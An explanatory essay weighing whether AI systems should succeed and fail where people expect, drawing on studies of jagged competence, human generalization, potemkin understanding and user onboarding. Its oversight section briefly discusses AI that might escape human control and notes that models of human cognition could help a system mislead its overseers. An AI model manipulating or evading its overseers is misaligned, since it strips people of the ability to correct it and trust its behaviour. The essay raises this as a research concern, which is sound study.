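# Should AI Systems Be Designed to Have a Humanlike Competence Profile?

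## What a competence profile is and why people expect a human one

The competence profile of an AI system is the pattern of what it can and cannot do across tasks. Two systems can have the same average score but different profiles. Suppose each answers 80% of the questions on a mathematics exam correctly. The first misses the fifth of the questions that students also find hardest, while the second misses a fifth scattered over the whole exam, including a few that nearly every student gets right. A teacher who had marked half of each system's answers could guess which of the remaining questions the first system missed, but couldn't do the same for the second.

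Anyone who gives a task to an AI system has to make a guess like the teacher's. Most people guess as they would about a colleague, assuming that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often violated this assumption. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) illustrates how badly it can fail with the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business-school exam but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The design question is whether developers should give AI systems a humanlike profile, so that the assumption holds, or whether it is better to change what users expect.

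*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking artificial general intelligence, divides cognition into ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The plan is to give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then mark where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. The resulting profile shows broad gaps well, but it is too coarse for the teacher's problem, because a system could reach the 60th percentile in reasoning by failing easy items and passing hard ones. Predicting failures requires a profile of performance on individual tasks.

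There is also no single human profile to copy. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the phrase "human-level intelligence" because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. So "humanlike" has to refer to patterns that most people share, and there are three candidates.

### Three senses of "humanlike"

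A competence profile can be humanlike in its order of difficulty. The human difficulty of a task is the share of people who get it wrong, and a system is humanlike in this sense if it fails mostly on the tasks that people fail. Difficulty concordance is how closely the system's failures follow this pattern. It doesn't measure the level of performance, so a system far better than any person could still have high concordance if its few remaining failures were on the tasks people find hardest.

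A competence profile also includes the links between skills. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but that this doesn't hold for AI.

The remaining sense concerns the kinds of error a system makes. A chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux use this example to show that two answers can be equally useless even though only the first is a misunderstanding a person might have. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising three chess endgames, each a mate in one move. The models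 wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, with a board and draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues accept that later models might get this task right, but they object to the type of failure, which they call "alien", because nobody would think to look for it.

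The links between skills need more care than the other two, because the evidence for them in people comes from comparing many individuals. Psychologists give a battery of tests to many people and find that those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. But a correlation between skills can't be calculated from one person's scores, or one model's, if there is only one score on each test.

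Testing one person repeatedly measures something different from comparing people with each other. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each to see whether a person's good days at one task were also good days at the others. The patterns varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern across people, with *g* much less prominent. So even for humans, "memory and reasoning go together" describes how people differ from one another and is weak evidence about how abilities are related within one person.

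For AI, the phrase can mean one of two things. The first is that scores on different tests correlate across many models, and models show this pattern more strongly than humans do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks (standard test sets). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) had also found a general factor stronger than the human one, in a much larger sample of 591 models. Much of the correlation probably arises because, as Krakauer points out, early models were bad at everything, later ones were good at everything, and they learned from overlapping data. Among models released from September 2024 onward, the figure fell to 64%, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only four models and a smaller set of tests. The larger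 limitation is that a buyer may be able to infer from the correlation that the model with the better mathematics score probably writes better code, but not which mathematics questions that model will miss.

The other reading is a conditional prediction about one model, namely how likely it is to succeed at B given that it succeeded at A. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) built a framework around this prediction in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They write b(x | x′, f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after that person has seen its answer to question x′. The human generalization function is the rule people use to get from the answer they saw to that belief. A model fits this function well if a few exchanges leave the user with accurate beliefs about how it will do on other questions. For a single system, this reading is the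 more useful one because it matches the decision a user faces.

All three senses concern competence, which is separate from appearance. A name, a voice, warmth and the use of "I" can make a system seem like a person without changing any of its answers. In one experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux varied only the presentation. Some participants saw an AI with a name, a typewriter effect and descriptions in the active voice, while others saw a neutral "black box". Conversely, a plain text box with no personality could fail exactly where people do. Appearance matters to the design question because it may strengthen the expectation of a human profile in a system that lacks one.

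### The ability model

The expectation itself has a simple structure, which Dreyfuss and Raux call the Ability Model. They take it from item response theory, the statistics that test designers use to estimate students' proficiency. Each person has an ability, each task has a difficulty, both lie on one scale, and the gap between them sets the chance of success. In the simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

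When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. Two points of spare ability raise it to 88%.

Suppose an observer thinks a new colleague is equally likely to have ability 0 or ability 3, then sees the colleague fail an easy task, of difficulty −2. A person of ability 0 fails that task about 12% of the time, and a person of ability 3 only about 0.7% of the time. Because the weaker person is about 18 times as likely to fail, the probability of low ability rises from 50% to about 95%. A failure on a hard task, of difficulty 3, would be much weaker evidence. The weaker person fails it 95% of the time, but the stronger one fails it half the time, so the probability of low ability rises only to about 66%. Success, by contrast, is strong evidence of high ability on a hard task and hardly any evidence on an easy one.

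| What the observer sees | Probability of low ability | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 27% |
| Failure on the easy task | 95% | 7% |
| Failure on the hard task | 66% | 20% |
| Success on the easy task | 47% | 29% |
| Success on the hard task | 9% | 46% |

This reasoning is sound for a colleague, where one failure on an easy task rightly cuts the forecast for hard work from 27% to 7%. For an AI system, the same calculation works only if the formula uses the system's own task difficulties. Observers don't know those, so they use human ones instead. Dreyfuss and Raux call this substitution human projection. In their model, perceived difficulty is λ times human difficulty plus (1 − λ) times the system's true difficulty, where λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the degree of projection. Their experiments found that people do project. If the system's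 order of difficulty differs from the human one, observers will dismiss a useful system after one silly mistake, or trust it with easy work because it did something impressive.

The single scale is a simplification even for people, who have specialties, and observers seem to allow for this. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people who see a model answer college physics questions will expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but will conclude nothing about its grasp of Japanese literature. This suggests that observers assume a separate ability for each family of subjects. That assumption does little to prepare them for surprises within a family, such as a system that handles advanced mathematics but gets a primary-school problem wrong.

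### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means failing at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard. Bhatia (2026) gives a small, clear example in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid of numbered tiles with one gap, and the player slides the tiles into order. Bhatia trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions, all starting from random scrambles. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new scrambles. But when given a board one move away from solved, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. The model was highly confident in its opening mistakes, assigning them a probability above 97%.

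The model did poorly on boards that were rare in its training data. A random scramble lands within 20 moves of the solution about once in three million times, so the data contained almost no boards that a six-year-old could finish. This toy case, with a single source of data, shows how jaggedness can arise but not how jagged commercial systems are.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Usage varies. Gans uses the phrase to mean uneven reliability across tasks that look similar, hidden behind a good average, and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) similarly describes strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Neither definition mentions people; the comparison with human expectations comes from the related phrase "jagged frontier".

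That phrase goes back to an experiment first reported in 2023, with journal publication by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that human graders scored about 32% higher. (Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, had originally given 40%.)

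The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those also given an overview of how to prompt it. Yet the AI users' recommendations scored higher for coherence, at 6.9 with GPT-4 alone and 7.3 with the overview, against 5.9 without AI.

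The experimenters had designed the two assignments to be similarly complex, and consultants could not easily tell whether each one was within GPT-4's limits. The experimenters had also pretested the brand problem to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The result therefore measures the damage when skilled people rely on a system beyond its limits, not how often this happens. The limits of a 2023 model are also out of date.

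### Raising the floor or lowering the ceiling

A developer can give a model a humanlike profile by two routes, and an example from Vafa and colleagues shows both. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user of the second model may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives it the three types of problem equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The more capable model therefore does worse in use than the arithmetic-only model, which makes no errors because its user trusts it only with arithmetic.

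The developer can fix the uneven model by adding single-variable calculus. This raises the floor, because the model no longer fails at tasks that people find easier than the ones it already does. The developer can instead lower the ceiling by removing multivariable calculus or having the model decline such problems. Either change makes the user's inference safe, but raising the floor is much more valuable. Even with its errors, the uneven model solved two of the three types of problem, and lowering its ceiling leaves only one.

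Mineault and colleagues argue for raising the floor. They attribute many gaps to mental functions that leave little trace in written text, such as monitoring one's own work, and they propose training on records of human thought: eye movements, people thinking aloud, brain recordings, and cognitive models fitted to behaviour. In the ability model, a system with a fully raised floor is an agent of very high ability, and the order of difficulty would not require a ceiling. The case for a ceiling therefore needs a different reason. Some failures on easy tasks may prove hard to fix, or a system's breadth of knowledge, greater than any one person's, may lead users to assume it has judgement it lacks.

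One remedy is to shape AI systems so that they succeed and fail where users would expect a person to. Another is to leave the systems as they are and teach people how AI differs, so that they stop judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. A third is to make the failures easy to learn without making them humanlike, since users who can see where a system becomes unreliable can work around its limits, even those no person would have. Few authors propose only one remedy. Dreyfuss and Raux, for instance, suggest both changing how models learn and training the people who use them.

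## The case for making AI succeed and fail where people expect

People have had a long time to learn how others make mistakes, and many institutions rely on that knowledge. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same job for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice so that an error in one entry causes an imbalance, and appeal courts review the decisions of lower courts. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, use these examples to explain what is at stake when AI takes over the work. These checks will also work on an AI system to the extent that its mistakes are humanlike, but people will have to invent new checks for other kinds of mistakes.

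### Checks built for human mistakes

Human mistakes have features that make them easier to catch. People tend to make them at the edge of what they know, and more often when tired or distracted. The mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. And a person who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". According to Schneier and Sanders, large language models make mistakes seemingly at random across all topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats. They add that models present mistakes as confidently as correct answers.

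Errors that cluster by topic take much less work to find, even if the checker doesn't know in advance which topic they fall in. Suppose a report contains 200 answers, ten on each of 20 topics, and ten of the answers are wrong. If all ten errors are in the one topic the writer didn't understand, a checker who reads one answer per topic will find an error there, read the other nine answers on that topic, and have found every error after 29 checks. If the errors are scattered at random, the first 20 checks find one error on average, and about a third of the time they find none. Finding one doesn't help locate the others, so the checker has to read all 200 answers. Human errors rarely cluster this neatly, but they cluster enough to make sampling a person's work useful.

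The claim about randomness describes the models of early 2025, and it may be too strong even for those. Errors can look random simply because people don't see the pattern. The model that Bhatia trained on the 15 puzzle failed on boards close to the solution, so its errors were clustered, though not where a checker would think to look. Schneier and Sanders also list ways language models resemble people. Small changes in wording alter their answers, as they alter people's answers in opinion polls, and some models retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle.

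Schneier and Sanders propose research on engineering models that make more humanlike mistakes. Developers already train chatbots with human feedback, rewarding responses that human raters approve of. Schneier and Sanders suggest using the same method to penalize mistakes more heavily the less intelligible they are. The chatbot asked about car seats would then receive a larger penalty for recommending a baby food than for explaining where to install the seat. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly propose that human-feedback training take into account how difficult humans find a task. Whether such training can change a model's competence profile is an empirical question.

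The other direction is to build new checks for machine mistakes. One check is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a human expert would not put up with, and combine the answers. Schneier and Sanders do not choose between the two directions. Their closing advice is to confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its actual abilities, and this applies whichever direction succeeds.

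Exams are another check that people designed for each other. A school exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet a good mark is convincing evidence that a student understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error.

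Mancoridis and colleagues write F_h for the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the correct interpretation f*. They call a set of questions S a "keystone" if it is just large enough to rule out every human misconception, so that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A good exam is built from keystones. It is a valid test of language models if the interpretations open to them, F_l, are the same as F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h. A model with a misconception outside F_h can answer every keystone question correctly and still not understand the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend. Their result gives a precise argument for a humanlike profile, because if a model had only human misconceptions, its mark on any exam written for people could be interpreted in the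 same way as a person's.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where random guessing would have misclassified half, and failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not rhyme.

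These models are now well behind the best. The contrast with people also depends on assuming that a person who can define a concept understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues justify this by saying that "we have faith" in people who can define a haiku clearly. Teachers may doubt the assumption, because some students can recite a definition but not use it.

### When the better model does worse

Catching errors after the fact is one problem. Another is that people decide what to ask a model in the first place, and the framework of Vafa and colleagues shows how a badly fitting profile can make those decisions go wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. If p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when model f answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

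Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

With a general-purpose model, users choose the questions, and they choose partly by what they believe the model can do. So Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the distribution of questions that people put to this particular model:

human-deployed performance = Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The model now affects the score through both t and h. Answering more questions correctly still raises t. The model's behaviour also affects h, because users who get a false impression of its abilities will give it questions it can't answer.

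This second effect removes a guarantee that benchmarks provide. One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question the other does. On any fixed set of questions, the dominant model scores at least as well, but it can score worse when people choose which questions to ask each model. For example, if a user asks the dominant model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a different question that it gets right, the dominant model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1.

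Nobody uses AI like that, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. The two mathematics models described earlier show how a reversal could happen to a sensible user. Suppose the user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model 1 can do only arithmetic, and the user gives it only the arithmetic questions. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and the user trusts it with all 300 questions. Each right answer is worth 1, and each wrong answer is worth −c.

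| Situation | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, used for arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Model 2, trusted with all mathematics | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 − 100c |
| Model 2, after the user learns of the gap | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Model 2, after the developer fills the gap | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Model 1 is more useful than an over-trusted Model 2 when an error does more harm than a right answer does good, that is, when c is above 1. For someone collecting party ideas, c is close to zero, so Model 2 is the better choice. For someone calculating drug doses, c may be in the hundreds.

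The two bottom rows complicate the case for shaping the model. The user loses 100c through misplaced trust, and that loss disappears if either the developer fills the gap or the user learns about it. Filling the gap adds another 100, but only because the model has gained a skill. So the example supports making the model's profile and users' expectations match, but it doesn't settle which should change. Scale favours changing the model, because a developer fills the gap once for everybody, while each user has to discover it separately, perhaps through a damaging error.

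### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize in practice, collecting 18,972 judgments. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. When questions were paired at random, most people didn't revise their estimates because they saw no connection between the two. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates, and used it to select more such pairs over seven rounds.

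The pattern in these judgments largely fits the ability model. By BERT's estimates, people revised their judgments 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. A correct answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that a hard chemistry question would be answered correctly, but a wrong answer damaged it.

But some participants gave reasons that nobody would apply to a colleague. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another considered which questions a model could answer by searching online. These people expected a computer to be good at what computers are good at. A model that found the same questions hard as people do would disappoint them, so making AI fail where people expect differs somewhat from giving it human weaknesses.

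A developer can aim for people's expectations only if those expectations follow a pattern, and the survey suggests that they do. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81). A predictor that used only whether the earlier answer was right managed 60%. The test favoured BERT, because two-thirds of the pairs came from the 1% it had rated most likely to change beliefs and the rest from the 1% it had rated least likely. The researchers also used the majority response of at least eight people to each pair. One person's reaction to an ordinary pair of questions is probably much harder to predict.

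Vafa and colleagues then asked how well eight language models fit these expectations. Their score rewards confidence in questions the model gets right and doubt about questions it gets wrong, and it puts more weight on the wrong ones as the stakes rise. If an error counts α times as much as a right answer, a user should rely on the model only when the chance of success is at least α / (1 + α). Equal weights give a threshold of 50%, and a weight of 99 gives a threshold of 99%. Three of the eight models show the pattern:

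| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds. At 99%, it came last and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people rely on them where they shouldn't.

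This is weak evidence for a reversal. All the models are old, and at the 99% threshold the eight scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392, based on 500 pairs of questions. The beliefs are also BERT estimates of what people would think, rather than answers from people who had used these models.

The scoring rule also matters. With errors weighted 99 to 1, the score is close to the average doubt users would have about the questions a model gets wrong, roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. This average gives GPT-4 almost no credit for getting fewer questions wrong, so a cautious user might still have met fewer errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. The framework implies that a reversal is possible, but how often one happens is unknown.

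A smaller experiment in the same study supports the case more directly. It used high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, and participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions about the next answer were more accurate when a person was answering, both when they were confident it would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Because participants couldn't tell who was answering, their attitudes to AI can't explain the difference. The human answers must have been easier to extrapolate from. The result needs repeating, because the experiment covered only two kinds of task and 15 people supplied all the human answers.

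Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in MIT's news article about the study, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). He says that models don't show the patterns of expertise that people do. In the survey data, Llama-2 (70B) worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a piece of basic arithmetic wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged which of two simple scenarios was clearly immoral. Rambachan wants developers to take the human generalization function into account when they train models and update them with human feedback. He also thinks that people may get better at predicting models by using them more, which would weaken the reason for training them this way.

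### Failing less and failing differently

Mineault and colleagues think unexpected failures will remain a problem even as models improve and fail less often, because the type of failure matters as well as the number. In their view, AI systems that fail unpredictably "resist integration into human social networks". A team can work around a weak member if the others know what to double-check, but this is much harder when that member's next mistake could be anywhere.

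As part of their evidence, Mineault and colleagues compare how success declines as tasks get longer for AI models and for people. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, then divide the length that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of failing were the same in every minute of work, this ratio would be about 0.3. It has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people. Mineault and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign that the risk falls as the work goes on, because people learn during the task, notice their errors and recover. If so, a manager has good reason to relax when a colleague is halfway through a long job without trouble, but less reason when an AI system is at the same point.

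This matters for design because the ratio has hardly changed while ability has greatly increased. The length of task that the best models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a factor of 240. More capable models fail less often at any given task length, but the distribution of their failures has not become more human.

However, part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.04 may arise because the human figure pools many workers. If some of them lack the skill for a task and fail early, those who remain are more able, and the risk of failure will appear to fall even if nobody ever recovers from a mistake.

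Mineault and colleagues want failures to be detectable and interpretable, and they describe training on human cognitive processes as one way to achieve this. For them, a humanlike profile is therefore a means to that goal. A system that reliably flagged its own errors would achieve much of the same goal, even if the errors were strange.

### Overseeing systems that nobody can safely test

The stakes are highest for AI systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger write that to delegate work to AI safely, people must be able to instruct it, regain control when instructions fail, and comprehend it, which means understanding how it works and foreseeing what it will do.

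Employers can understand human employees comparatively easily by introspection. People's minds have a lot in common, so asking "what would I do in her place?" gives a usable forecast. This method fails with AI. Critch and Krueger cite an experiment on a network that sorted small images into categories with 86% accuracy. For 68% of the images, changing a single pixel was enough to produce a wrong answer, though the change would not affect a person's answer. They separate two problems. The first is that the network generalizes badly beyond its training data, which limits its competence. The second is that it does so in ways that surprise people, so their understanding of what the network can do generalizes badly too.

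People can correct a bad forecast about ordinary software by watching what happens, but this is too dangerous with a system that might escape human control. As Critch and Krueger remark, testing whether it would overthrow society is not an experiment one would like to run. Overseers have to observe the system in safe conditions and infer how it will behave in dangerous ones. Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of inference, but here the stakes are far higher and overseers would have no chance to learn from a mistake.

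Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, ties AI autonomy to a similar condition. It observes that people usually trust someone's judgement as far as they have insight into that person's intentions and abilities, through direct checks or a track record. But a track record is useful only if success on past tasks predicts success on the next ones, and a jagged profile makes that prediction less reliable.

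Even so, this argument does more to establish the problem than to support a humanlike profile as the remedy. Such a profile would help overseers judge what a system can do but would reveal little about its goals. Critch and Krueger call instead for research on comprehension, including tools for inspecting a system's inner workings, mathematical proofs about its behaviour, and calibrated confidence reports. A system is calibrated if, of the statements it rates as 90% likely, about 90% are true. Calibration would supply the admissions of ignorance that Schneier and Sanders find missing, without changing which errors the system makes.

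Some theoretical work takes people's expectations as they are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how a model of what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour could help align systems too advanced for those evaluators to judge unaided. The paper leaves testing its practical proposal to future work.

Critch and Krueger warn that detailed models of human cognition could help AI systems work with people but could also help them manipulate people. Training AI on human thought processes, as Mineault and colleagues propose, might therefore make a system's failures easier to foresee while also helping it understand how to mislead its overseers.

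### What the case assumes

Shaping the model is the right remedy only if people's expectations are stable, shared and costly to change.

A developer who designs a model around people's expectations needs those expectations to be stable. Vafa and colleagues accept that the human generalization function may change as people come to understand language models better, and they recommend repeating the survey over time. They collected their data when most people had little experience of these systems. If a developer trained a model to fit those expectations, users might expect something else a few years later. Institutional arrangements such as audit procedures, licensing exams and rules of appeal change more slowly than individuals' expectations, and the argument from human mistakes is strongest for them.

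The evidence that expectations are shared is weaker than the survey's size suggests. Vafa and colleagues measured the function in the aggregate and say that it may differ from person to person. An accountant and a teenager who watch a model reconcile a ledger will draw different conclusions about what else it can do. If expectations differ greatly between groups of users, no single profile can fit them all, and a developer would have to decide whose expectations to follow. A profile based on the human order of difficulty has an advantage here, since almost everyone knows that multiplication is easier than calculus.

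A short warning may be enough to correct users' beliefs about a single large gap, like the missing calculus in the example. Warnings are much less practical for thousands of small gaps, particularly if each new model closes some and opens others, because what users learned about the old model then stops being true. Shaping the model to fit users' expectations is most attractive for a product that millions of people use briefly, without training, on questions where errors have serious consequences. It is much less useful for a hospital department whose staff work with one system every day and can learn where it goes wrong.

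## The case for teaching people how AI differs

A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain it, but it can train its own staff. That is one reason to correct what users believe about a system's competence profile instead of changing the profile. Another is that people buy AI systems for what the systems do better than people, and reshaping a profile to match human expectations could remove some of that advantage. In the calculus example, a user who knew about Model 2's gap avoided the errors and could still use the model for multivariable calculus.

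Mueller (2020) makes an early version of this case in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*. The title refers to people's habit of expecting a machine's intelligence to work like their own. He focuses on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, and lists three ways to deal with the mismatch: change the AI, change the human through training, or change the interaction, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that led to its label.

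Mueller's doubts about changing the AI apply only to changes that make it less capable. People adopt these systems because they are better, faster or cheaper than humans, so he thinks it may be counterproductive to "hobble" them with human weaknesses such as forgetting. He welcomes changes that bring a system closer to human expectations without making it less capable, such as getting it to recognize objects by their three-dimensional shape, which improves it where it falls short of people. Schneier and Sanders don't want forgetful models either, so Mueller's objection counts mainly against reducing abilities that exceed people's, and against any training that makes mistakes easier to understand but also more frequent.

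### Showing people both sides of a limit

User training normally concentrates on what a system can do. Mueller would first find where the system behaves differently from what people expect, then give users worked examples of those cases, including failures. One such case is blurred images. People take in overall shape before detail, so they can see that a blurred figure is a person even when they can't tell its age or sex, but the same blur can make a classifier give the wrong answer. A lesson might show one photograph at several levels of blur, with the classifier's label under each, so that users see roughly how much blur makes the classifier unreliable.

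Some limits take only a sentence to teach. Many classifiers of that period chose from a fixed list of 1,000 categories, which included over 100 types of dog but no plain "dog". When shown an unfamiliar dog, these classifiers named a particular breed, and users could mistake this precision for confidence. Users who know about the list can discount this kind of error.

Mueller reports no trial of such lessons, but Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested a similar method. They assume that people facing a new case recall similar cases from training and do what worked there, or follow their old habits if they recall none. Each teaching example therefore covers a neighbourhood of similar cases. An algorithm picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would prevent the most errors. If people do learn this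 way, and one lesson holds throughout each neighbourhood, the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement possible with that number of examples. For each example, the learner also sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the neighbourhood and one just outside it.

The trial involved 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers had first considered a leading real model, but its errors formed only a few small clusters. One group of 50 worked through nine examples and wrote down a rule after each. In the test, this group had to decide whether to hand a question to the AI without seeing its answer, while an untaught group of 50 could see the answer first. On a 0–100 measure of how well answers matched the correct wording, the taught group scored 58.2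 and the untaught group 57.6. Teaching may have made up for not seeing the AI's answers, but the comparison can't show how much it helped.

Half of the taught workers wrote correct rules, such as "the AI is good at soccer", and they scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the other half. Teaching may not explain the whole difference, because careful workers probably write better rules and also answer better. Even the workers who wrote correct rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI, although anyone who followed a correct rule would have scored close to 100 on the topics it covered. People seem to be able to describe a system's limits correctly and still not act on them.

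*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used real AI systems and gave learners ready-made rules about when to rely on them. An algorithm looks for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model then describes each group in words and revises the description until it separates the group from similar cases outside it. One group was clear, uncongested highways at night. Learners try a case from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule.

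One set of participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 people in each condition. Another set answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
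| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice beside each case instead of onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The traffic-light result is the best evidence that this kind of teaching improves people's work. Onboarding added 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people also decided faster. Everyone, with or without onboarding, had read a fact sheet giving the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from the fact sheet.

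Onboarding did not help participants with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point to how much better GPT-3.5 did than the participants, and to the model's explanations, which often expressed uncertainty. The performance gap alone could explain the result, because knowing that the AI is weak in a subject doesn't help someone whose own answer is even less likely to be correct.

An easier method is to show people similar cases and let them draw their own conclusions. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would correctly label pictures as baseball or not baseball. Some participants also saw each picture's four "nearest neighbors", the images most similar to it by the classifier's own internal measure. In the last block of 20 pictures, those who saw neighbors predicted an average of 14.3 correctly, compared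 with 12.8 for those who didn't. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so a participant who predicted success every time would have scored 14. Learning how a machine groups things can apparently also distort a person's own judgement. People who saw the neighbors got worse at recognizing baseball themselves, falling from 98.9% accuracy to about 93%.

### Teaching people to predict language models

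The failure on exam questions could mean that people learned nothing about GPT-3.5, or that they couldn't use what they learned. To find out which, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) repeated the study with the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked participants whether they would use the AI for each question instead of having them answer it. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants made better choices, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

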